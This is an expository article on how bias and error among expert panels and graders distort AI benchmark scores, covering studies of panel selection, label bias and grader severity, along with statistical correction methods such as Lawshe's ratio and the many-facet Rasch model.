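Experts who agree with one another can all be wrong in the same direction, and measuring their agreement won't detect this. Some biases arise before grading, from how the experts are chosen or what they take for granted when they write questions. Others come from a grader's habits, beliefs about who wrote an answer, or mistaken predictions about how an idea will turn out. Experts and the organisations that pay them may also have a stake in the result.

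### Who joins the panel

The choice of experts biases a score if the panel differs from the wider profession in a way that affects its judgements. Researchers often describe their panels, but they rarely test whether a different panel would have given different scores.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from an AI system with ideas from specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. The researchers recruited participants through social media, researchers' chat groups and a conference. For logistical reasons, all participants had to be in the United States. Most of the 79 reviewers were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Professors or researchers abroad might have judged the ideas differently, but the study had no such group to compare.

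The choice of specialty can change a study's conclusion. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* compared plain-language versions of medical reports written by people and by AI. Raters scored them out of 20 without knowing which were which. A sports scientist gave the AI versions an average of 17.9 and the human ones 16.8, while a geriatrician gave them 13.9 and 14.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Patient representatives preferred the AI versions, by 17.3 to 15.0. A study with only the sports scientist would have reported an advantage for AI that a study with only the geriatrician would not. But one person can't represent a specialty, so the difference may only reflect two people's tastes. The same problem limits what the three psychiatrists can show about schools of thought.

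An expert's theoretical loyalties can also affect what a test covers, as in the linguists' choice of grammatical constructions. Anthropocentric bias is a concern because expectations based on human minds can affect what an expert counts as a failure.

An expert's attitude to AI may also bias their judgement. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts written by people or by AI. Participants with PhD-level experience edited the AI abstracts heavily, unlike less experienced participants. When participants knew that an abstract came from AI, those willing to use AI changed it less. This suggests that a panel of AI enthusiasts would judge work more favourably if they knew it came from AI, although the number of edits is only an indirect measure of how good someone thinks a text is.

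Experts on an AI company's panel are probably more favourable to AI than their profession as a whole. A psychiatrist who thinks chatbots should never counsel patients, for example, is likely to decline an invitation to write a rubric for one. The absence of such experts would tend to raise the model's scores, especially on criteria about whether an AI should be giving the advice at all. Measuring the effect would require ratings from experts who had declined to take part.

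### What experts find obvious

People who know a subject well can forget which parts of it were hard to learn. Education researchers call this the expert blind spot. For example, a mathematician may see an equation as the simplest form of a problem and assume that beginners do too.

Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, asked 105 teachers to rank mathematics problems by how difficult they expected students to find them. Such problems can present the same calculation as an equation, such as 6x + 10 = 70, or in words, such as finding the hourly wage of a waiter who earned $70 in six hours, including $10 in tips. The teachers tended to believe that students learn to handle symbols before they can solve problems in words. High school teachers were the most likely to believe this, and they predicted students' performance least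 accurately.

High school teachers usually have more mathematical training than elementary teachers, but they also teach different students, so training may not explain the result. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino tested that explanation more directly in 2003 with trainee teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems, which contradicted how students performed.

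Misjudged difficulty can also distort a pass mark. In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a barely qualified candidate and estimates the probability, pᵢ, that this person would answer question i correctly. The expert's pass mark is the sum of these estimates:

pass mark = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The panel then averages its members' pass marks. Suppose the estimates for a 50-question test average 0.70, giving a pass mark of 35. If barely qualified people actually answer only 60% of the questions correctly, they will score 30 and fail. A language model that scored 32 would also seem to fall below the professional minimum, even though it outscored them.

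In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) had 26 sixth-grade teachers predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers' predictions were more accurate for the whole group than for borderline students, but not very accurate for either. Experts estimating the performance of people they have never met will probably do no better. But Impara and Plake had reported a year earlier that teachers could tell very well which questions were harder. An expert's ranking of questions by difficulty may therefore be useful even when the expert's pass mark is wrong.

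An expert's blind spot can raise or lower a model's score. The expert may leave an obvious step out of a rubric, so a model that skips it loses no marks, or may leave necessary information out of a question, so a capable model fails. The evidence for this blind spot comes from classrooms, and the effect on AI tests could be larger or smaller. Test makers can avoid relying on experts' estimates of difficulty by trying the questions on models, although this has drawbacks, as Humanity's Last Exam showed.

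### Severity and the halo effect

A strict grader makes a comparison unfair if one model gets that grader more often than another. In the study of mental-health replies by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrist A's scores averaged 4.19 on a five-point scale across all criteria, and psychiatrist C's averaged 3.64. Both graded every reply, so C's strictness could not put one model at a disadvantage. If A had graded only one model and C only another, two equally good models would have appeared 0.55 points apart.

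A less extreme imbalance produces a smaller error. If A grades a share p of the first model's replies and a share q of the second's, and C grades the rest, the false gap is

0.55 × (p − q).

With shares of 60% and 40%, the first model gains 0.11 points that it didn't earn.

Adding 0.55 to all of C's scores would not correct the problem, because C was not strict on every criterion. C's average was about 0.9 points lower than A's on the six criteria for quality, but about 0.4 points higher on the two criteria for harm. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among four raters. One rater's average score for how far a model had recognised a user's delusions was 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. On some other measures, different raters gave the highest averages. The study used the median of the four ratings, which limits the influence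 of one unusual rater.

The halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression of an answer, or of one feature of it, influences the scores for other features. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and safe, but one reads better and deserves one more point for style. If the grader also gives that answer an extra half point each for accuracy and safety because of its style, its lead doubles from one point to two. The evidence that it is the better answer also looks stronger than it is, because the three scores seem independent but partly reflect the same impression.

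When scores for different qualities are strongly correlated, experts may not be judging each quality separately. In the psychiatrists' ratings, the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were judging overall risk. That is plausible, but the correlation may also reflect a real pattern if the worst replies are the ones people are most likely to act on. A low correlation doesn't prove that the grading was careful. C's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of only 0.051, but C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries, which left little variation that could correlate with empathy.

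Replacing experts with automated judges may not remove the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with trained essay graders. The first comparison suggested that the models' halo effect was at least as large as the graders'. But when both used the same scoring scheme, no model showed a larger effect than the more susceptible of the human raters. The study leaves the question open, but it gives no reason to think that models are immune.

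### Knowing or guessing who wrote an answer

Researchers can test whether a label affects grades by putting different labels on the same work. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, gave 60 master's students of translation two Chinese versions of an English text about festivals, one by a professional and one by GPT-4. Half of the students saw the correct labels and half saw them swapped, so each translation was labelled as human and as AI work equally often. Any real difference in quality between the two would therefore cancel out.

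The students gave translations labelled as human an average of 13.67 points out of 15, and those labelled as AI 12.35. Fluency accounted for 0.68 of the 1.32-point difference, and the rest was split about equally between fidelity and completeness. A grader can check the last two against the original text, but fluency depends more on taste, so it leaves more room for prejudice. The students also made more corrections to translations labelled as AI (7.48 on average, against 6.35).

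This is good evidence that the labels caused the difference, but it comes from students who worked with only one source text. They may also have guessed the study was about the labels, since each translation had one at the top of the page. Experienced translators might react less strongly to the labels, or have firmer prejudices.

*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) studied 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists in Sweden. They rated answers to readers' letters in a newspaper advice column without being told which were written by the newspaper's experts and which by a chatbot built on GPT-4. They guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. On a five-point scale for emotional empathy, they gave 4.12 to answers they believed were human and 2.42 to answers they believed were AI. When the answers were grouped by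 their actual source, the AI answers scored higher, at 3.45 against 3.05 for the human ones.

The gap of 1.70 points probably overstates the effect of belief. The researchers did not assign the beliefs, so a clinician may have disliked a cold answer first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. Cao and Zhou swapped the labels in their experiment, which rules out this explanation for the translators.

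A prejudice against AI lowers a model's score relative to a person's only if graders can tell the two apart. If graders take off d points whenever they believe an answer is AI, the model's disadvantage is

d × (share of AI answers they think are AI − share of human answers they think are AI).

If experts guess at random which texts are AI-written, they judge equal shares of the AI and human texts to be AI, so even a strong prejudice against AI puts the AI texts at no disadvantage. In one experiment covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, so they mistook 36% of the human texts for AI. Applying the translators' penalty of 1.32 points to these rates would give a disadvantage of 1.32 × (0.57 − 0.36), or about 0.28 points. If the texts were visibly labelled, the disadvantage would be the full 1.32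 points.

Specialists in several other studies in the review, including surgeons who reviewed research abstracts, also struggled to identify AI writing. But removing the labels does not always hide the source. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and ChatGPT's advice about medicines, all three evaluators could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT. The physicians scored higher, and the evaluators' prejudice against ChatGPT may have contributed to that lead.

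Professional loyalty seems to be a weak source of bias, at least when experts don't know who wrote what. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 US law professors wrote and answered 40 questions about contracts. They then made 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI answers, and preferred the AI answers 75% of the time on average. They might have been judging the style of the AI answers rather than the legal reasoning, but they showed no general preference for their colleagues' work.

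Automated judges can be biased against AI writing too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 language models judged passages for literary style. People chose AI passages 13.7 percentage points more often, and the language models 34.3 points more often, when the labels were swapped so that those passages appeared to be human-written.

The wording of a disclosure can also affect ratings. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had language models review the same scientific papers with different statements about AI use. A statement that the authors had used AI for writing, coding or research help made no significant difference to any model's ratings. All the models gave lower ratings when the statement named an AI as the author. When the statement described an AI research agent, a model called Argon lowered its rating by 0.48 points on average, but by 0.32 if it had to write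 a review first. An automated judge that sees which system wrote an answer may therefore be less fair than a person who doesn't.

### Predicting what will work

Experts sometimes have to grade an answer before anyone knows how well it will work, as when a psychiatrist estimates whether a reply will lead to harm or a scientist estimates whether a proposed experiment will succeed. Such predictions can be poor even in an expert's own field. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

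Si and colleagues provide rare evidence of how such errors can favour AI, because they compared specialists' ratings of research ideas with later ratings of the finished projects. In the 2024 study, 49 specialists each proposed an idea for improving language models through better prompts. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that reviewers would not recognise the source.

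The reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones for novelty (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10) and slightly, but not significantly, lower for feasibility. Si and colleagues warn that the human ideas were probably not the specialists' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 specialists had thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 specialists reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

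| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at first, but lower at the end. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. The second panel may have been stricter, but that would have affected both groups. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from AI, so a preference for AI labels can't explain the result either.

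Before the projects began, reviewers often assumed that the experiments would work. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve publication at any conference if its experiments worked. Afterwards, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals also included studies with native speakers or other human judges, but the researchers replaced these with automated grading to save time and money. They made this change to six AI ideas and no human ones, but excluding those six did not change the conclusion.

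These explanations account for general optimism, but they don't fully explain why the AI ideas benefited more from it. Part of the reason may be that reviewers' overall scores in the first study had a correlation of 0.854 with excitement and only 0.097 with feasibility. An AI system that produces exciting proposals would score well with such reviewers, even if many of its proposals were impractical.

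Chance probably exaggerated the fall in the AI ideas' scores. Across all the ideas in the first study, AI ideas scored only about 0.4 points higher than human ones on expected effectiveness, but among the ideas that researchers carried out, the lead was 1.17. If the extra lead came from lucky reviews, it would have disappeared in the second round anyway. Without it, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores would have fallen by about 1.0 point more than the human ones, instead of the reported 1.8. That is still a substantial bias in favour of AI, though the ideas were about prompting and the AI system was much weaker than those of late 2026.

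### Money, jobs and attitudes to AI

Experts may have reasons to want a particular result, as the question writers did when they could win prizes for stumping the models. An organisation that pays for a test may also see the questions before its competitors do. This was the concern with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI produced with outside mathematicians.

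OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that formed the core of the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the test in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its model o3 that December. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but not OpenAI's ownership of the problems or its access to them.

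OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Some might have refused to help OpenAI, so the secrecy may also have affected who wrote the questions.

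Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with contributors, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its contract had not prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly.

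Epoch AI was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu had called this set "unseen-by-OpenAI", but Epoch AI's statement said that OpenAI would see the questions. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. He also said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on this set.

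Access to the answers could have raised OpenAI's score, but these accounts don't show that it did. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't clearly rule out other uses, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores. A test on 50 problems would detect only a large advantage, because the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points for a model that solves 25% of them.

Experts can also have a personal stake. The three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* co-authored the study, and the paper acknowledges that this may have affected their independence. Mental-health specialists have opinions about whether AI should have any role in their field, and Jafari and colleagues accept that such opinions probably influenced their psychiatrists' ratings.

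There is less evidence that fear of losing work makes experts harsher. Cao and Zhou asked their translation students whether AI would replace some translators, and 53% agreed. Agreement had almost no correlation with how many corrections the students made to translations labelled as AI (0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.30). The interval is wide enough to include a modest correlation, and the researchers compared the students' answers with their corrections, not with the grades they gave. Someone can also expect AI to replace some translators without fearing for their own job.

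## How can expert error and bias be found and reduced?

A faulty question is easiest to fix before any model has answered it, because a later correction means rescoring every model. But some faults appear only when experts start grading or when the results come in, so test-makers need different checks at each stage.

### Before the test goes into use

The most direct way to check an answer key is to have other experts answer the questions without seeing the key, as GPQA did. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen et al., 2026) did this for 25 research-level mathematics problems. Two experts had to solve each problem from scratch and judge whether it was ambiguous or incomplete. The team revised or dropped the problems that failed.

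This is a strong check, but it takes a lot of expert time. An expert estimated that one sample problem would take 40 to 50 hours to solve. If that were typical, having two people solve each of the test's 25 problems would take 2,000 to 2,500 hours.

Other teams check a sample of their questions. For *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, an independent solver re-answered 20 of 67 questions and matched the stored answer on 19. Even if the 20 were chosen at random, one mismatch would be compatible with an error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 25%.

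FrontierMath's problems also went through expert review, in which another mathematician checked each one for correctness, clarity and a unique answer. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems still found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. A new version in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

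Independent answering misses any mistake that the solvers share with the writer. It also doesn't show whether a question belongs in the test. For that, the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio in 1975. Each expert on a panel rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If nₑ of the N experts call it essential, the ratio is

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2).

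The ratio runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when exactly half the panel calls the item essential. If 8 of 10 experts call it essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6.

Eight "essential" votes from a panel of ten fall just short of the usual standard. In *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, Ayre and Scally (2014) calculated how many votes a panel needs before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If ten experts voted by coin toss, eight or more would choose "essential" 5.5% of the time, and nine or more 1.1% of the time. The usual limit is 5%, so a panel of ten needs nine votes, or a ratio of 0.80. A panel of five has to be unanimous, while a panel of 20 needs 15 votes. An earlier calculation had put the number for ten experts at eight because the researchers misread the output of a spreadsheet function.

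Doing better than chance is a low standard for agreement among experts. It suggests only that more than half of similar experts would call the item essential, and they might all have learned that from the same textbook. The ratio also can't show what the test leaves out, because experts rate only the items they are given. A panel of linguists could call every set in BLiMP essential without noticing that the test hardly covers ellipsis. Test-makers can reduce this problem by asking the panel to list the topics the test should cover before it sees the draft.

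Test-makers can use the Delphi method for decisions that need more than a vote, such as how many points to deduct for a dangerous mistake. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may change their answers. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

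Suppose physicians first propose penalties of 2 to 10 points for recommending aspirin to a feverish child. Those who chose 2 may raise their figure after reading a colleague's explanation of the danger. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous professor's rank can't sway the others. But experts may also move towards the middle because they are tired of defending an unusual view. Agreement in the last round therefore doesn't prove that the unusual view was wrong. If organisers ask for a reason with each change, they can better tell whether experts were persuaded or just tired.

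Delphi rounds do little to correct a bias that the whole panel shares. A test-maker can instead recruit experts who hold rival theories. In an adversarial collaboration, a practice that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, opponents design a study together and write down in advance which results would count against each side. Supporters of two theories of consciousness worked this way on a study published in 2025, and each theory conflicted with some of the results.

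Such an agreement might have shortened the dispute over 80 English sentences. After the results came out, the two teams argued about the instructions, the answer key, and whether people and models had done the same task. They could have settled these points before testing anything. But the method can't expose an assumption that both sides accept, and the losing side can still find a new reason to reject the result.

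### While experts grade

Blinding means hiding information that could influence a grader. Test-makers usually remove the systems' names, shuffle the answers and give them the same format. Graders may still recognise a system by its style.

Graders should also give their own scores before seeing one another's or an AI judge's. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a session in which a clinician reviewed 70 items about AI-written medical notes. Some items showed an AI panel's rejection and its reasons, while others showed no machine grade. The researchers classed the first kind as endorsement and the second as measurement, because someone who agrees with a verdict they have been shown might not have reached it alone.

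In calibration, graders score the same practice answers and discuss their differences. As with the clinicians who graded chatbots' handling of suicide risk, this can clear up misunderstandings about a rubric but may also teach everyone the organiser's preferences. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a grader's severity may also change over time. Testers can check for this by adding some previously scored answers to later batches and seeing whether the scores change.

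Examination companies have large pools of trained career graders, which limits the effect of any one grader. AI developers often hire a few people for a short project. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) argue in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that one or two unusual graders can then affect the results. They recommend overlapping assignments, with three to five people scoring each answer, so that testers can compare the graders.

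### Separating severity from quality

With overlapping assignments, testers can use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. It estimates the severity of each grader at the same time as the difficulty of each item and the ability of each system:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that a grader gives a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. The system's ability is θ, the item's difficulty is δ, and the grader's severity is λ. The last term, τₖ, is the threshold for moving up from k − 1 to k. For a yes-or-no criterion, it can be folded into δ, which gives

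P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ − λ)).

Suppose systems X and Y are equally good, with θ = 1, and every criterion has δ = 0. Grader A is lenient (λ = −0.5) and grader B is strict (λ = 0.5), so A will say yes 82% of the time and B 62%. If A grades only X and B grades only Y, X will score 20 points higher, and nobody can tell from the scores whether the gap comes from the systems or the graders.

Suppose A and B also grade the same 100 answers, all of similar quality, and A says yes to 82 and B to 62. The logarithm of the odds of a yes is about 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is stricter by about one unit. Adding that unit to Y's result makes the two systems' results equal.

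Adding 20 percentage points to all of B's scores would not correct for B's severity, because the gap between A and B depends on how good the system is. For a much better system, with θ = 4, A would say yes 99% of the time and B 97%, a difference of only 2 points.

Real studies need software to estimate all the values together. Two graders don't have to grade any of the same answers if a third grades some from each one's set. But if the graders fall into separate groups with no answers in common, the model can't compare severity between the groups.

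The model also assumes that the criteria measure a single quality, that each grader's strictness stays constant, and that the scores are otherwise independent. The halo effect violates the last assumption. One of the psychiatrists who graded mental-health replies violated the second by being strict on some criteria but not others.

The model's main limitation is that it measures severity relative to the other graders, so it can't detect a bias that the whole panel shares. The statistical model behind MENTAT's answer key can't detect a shared bias either.

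Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on summarising news. Fifteen trained graders had scored summaries from 17 AI set-ups, from human writers, and from a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. Among the AI systems, T5 had the highest raw average. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. Some of the top model's graders were severe, and one of them also favoured the middle of the scale.

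The new ranking is tentative. Many summaries had only one grader, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit a separate model for each source of summaries because the data could not support a joint one. Estimates from separate models don't necessarily share a zero point, so some of the change in ranking could come from the method. They call the work a proof of concept.

The thresholds can also reveal when the steps of a rating scale do not work as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments with a ten-question form for measuring hate speech. "Strongly agree" should have a higher threshold than "agree", but the models' thresholds were out of order for questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question (alpha 0.758), so someone who checked only agreement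 would have missed the problem.

### After the results are in

Once many models have taken a test, the pattern of their answers can reveal bad questions. Stronger models should usually do better than weaker ones on each question. If the five weakest models answer a question correctly and the five strongest don't, the question or its answer key is worth rechecking.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for faulty questions by measuring how closely success on each question correlated with success on the others. Reviewers, mostly subject specialists, then checked the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 questions from a benchmark (84%). Because only the most suspicious questions were reviewed, this figure isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark.

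Some faults were outside the question. One automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had apparently misread a seven as a three, because the two Thai numerals look alike. A subject expert who checked only the original question would have missed both faults.

No single statistic found all the invalid questions in a set of 997 school mathematics problems, 88 of which earlier reviewers had marked as invalid. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 AI models from at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes. More elaborate statistical methods can also mislead. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions, in which methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question statistics when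 there were few AI models or their abilities were unusually distributed.

These correlations don't work when every model fails a question, because the results don't vary. Testers can instead look at which wrong answers the models chose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice question in its statistics tests that at most one model had answered correctly, and found that two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam had wrong answer keys.

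*From Small to Large* (2026) took this further by having Claude Opus 5.5 examine 612 answer keys to medical questions without seeing other models' answers. A second AI reviewer then tried to defend each key that Opus had criticised. Of the 136 objections, 125 survived, including objections to the keys for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed. At least eight models had chosen the same answer on 94 of those 107 questions, and objections survived for 59 of the 94. The reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer on 45 of those 59 questions but not on the other 14, so a doubtful key doesn't mean that the models were right.

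Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking. But over half were questions that every model had failed, and removing those would raise the scores even if the answer keys were correct. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the objections.

Physics specialists judged benchmarks more harshly in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). They examined 152 cases from three benchmarks built from public sources. They blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 cases and the model for only four. Scores rose by an average of 46 points after the specialists excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading. The share of errors among the audited cases, like that among the questions Truong and colleagues selected, is not the error rate for all questions.

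A question can also favour one group of test-takers, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. To detect it, they check whether people from one group do better on the question than people from another group with the same overall ability. A tester could do the same with AI systems by comparing models from Chinese and American companies that score equally on the rest of a medical test. If 70% of the Chinese models and 45% of the American ones correctly answer a question about a Chinese guideline, the question favours the Chinese models. That is unfair in a test of general medical knowledge but may be appropriate in a test of practice in China.

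Experts seem to have trouble explaining why a test question shows group differences. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models on 42,180 English and mathematics questions from US school tests to predict these differences from a question's wording. Many of the words linked to a difference came from minor topics that the tests were supposed to cover. The researchers suggest that this is why expert reviews of such questions often give confusing or inconclusive results. They did not measure how often reviewers could predict a difference in advance, so the study is only indirect evidence that an expert's judgment that a question looks fair can't replace the statistics.

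Testers can apply the same idea to graders. Sachdeva and Boudol checked whether each language model's severity depended on which group a comment was about, and found that the models differed from human raters in this respect.

### One answer or a range of answers?

When experts disagree, a test-maker can settle on one answer or keep the range of judgements. There are good arguments for both, and the choice depends on why the experts disagree.

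People who favour a single answer point out that many disagreements are mistakes. If one physician misreads a dose, recording a two-to-one split makes the mistake look like a reasonable opinion. An adjudicator can return to the evidence and correct it. Statistical models can also infer a single answer without a meeting. Dawid and Skene's model estimates each grader's reliability and gives reliable graders more weight. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends that model to account for differences between items, such as how hard they are or how easy they are to guess.

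Suppose two graders who are each right 60% of the time say that an answer is safe, and one who is right 95% of the time says it isn't. If both verdicts were equally likely beforehand and the graders err independently, the odds that the answer is safe are

(0.6 / 0.4)² × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.118,

which is a probability of about 11%. A majority vote would have called it safe.

This calculation assumes that the answer is either safe or unsafe. People who prefer to keep the range of judgements object that some questions have no single truth for graders to discover. On those questions, adjudication replaces a real disagreement within the profession with one person's view, and a model that sides with the minority loses points for a position that many competent people hold. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes an alternative for judgements about racism in texts,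 which groups annotators who seem to share a perspective and gives each text a separate score for each group.

Adjudication is defensible when more evidence could settle the question, such as whether two drugs interact or whether a summary omits a diagnosis. The range of expert answers is worth keeping when experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence and understanding one another's reasons, as with MENTAT's questions about involuntary admission. To tell which case applies, a tester can show the graders the missing facts and ask again, which should remove most mistakes but leave differences of principle.

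Measuring the range of expert judgements also requires a large enough panel. If two of three experts prefer an answer, the share of the whole profession that agrees could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Some tests need a single rule even when experts disagree. For example, a chatbot must either remind users that it is an AI or not. A test-maker can reasonably choose a rule in such a case, but should present it as a policy, not an expert finding.

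### When models match or surpass the experts

All these methods depend on experts being a good source of correct answers, which becomes less certain when the model is more accurate than they are.

Consider a yes-or-no question on which an expert is right 80% of the time and a model 95%. If they disagree and their errors are independent, the probability that the expert is right is

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.17.

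An expert who simply overrules the model will therefore usually make the answer key worse. If experts' errors were independent, two experts who both contradict the model would be right 46% of the time, and three would be right 77% of the time. Their errors are probably correlated, so even three may be right less often than that.

Experts can still add a great deal if they give evidence instead of voting on whether an answer is correct. An expert who could not have solved a problem may be able to find a false step in a solution, or a patient record that contradicts it. Experts also know what a question is for, so a clinician may notice that no doctor would ever need to ask it, even if a model answers it correctly as written.

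Replacing the experts with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem either. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a mathematical result that a judge no more accurate than the model it is judging can at most halve the number of trusted answers testers need, even with statistical correction for the judge's bias. A team that would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

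Testers also have to decide which cases experts should see. Sending them only the cases that are difficult for an AI judge may not work well. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch models to scores that people and 17 fairly small language models gave to summaries of news articles, then measured how far the scores still differed from the Rasch models' predictions. The larger AI judges and the expert graders ranked the summaries fairly similarly (correlation 0.69), but the cases that were hard for the AI judges were almost unrelated to those that were hard for the experts (0.09). Across all the graders, the AI judges had more trouble than people in judging whether a summary was faithful to its article, and less in judging whether it was coherent.

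Experts have reason to check some of the cases that an AI judge has approved. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI system checked statements about heart disease against medical guidelines. A second model reviewed 300 statements that the system had accepted and agreed with 289. A clinician then judged the 11 disputed statements and 89 of the others, chosen at random, without seeing either model's verdict.

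The disputed statements were overrepresented in this sample, so the researchers had to weight the results. For example, if the clinician found errors in 5 of the 11 disputed statements and 2 of the 89 others, the estimated total would be 5 + 289 × (2/89) = 11.5 errors in 300, or 3.8%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 7%, nearly twice as high.

### Audits by models, and the risk of circularity

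Models can check thousands of questions that experts don't have time to read. When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 school mathematics questions, 98% of those it called invalid were faulty. However, the questions were easy, and most of the faults were in the automatic grading. Zhai and colleagues also used models to help repair Humanity's Last Exam.

On harder material, AI auditors can report more problems than people can easily interpret. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested five AI auditors on 50 biology tasks. Experts had already revised 17 of these tasks to fix 24 separate faults. Each auditor reported between 43 and 114 problems. Some of the extra findings may be real faults that the experts missed, and others may be false alarms, so experts have to check them before anyone changes the test.

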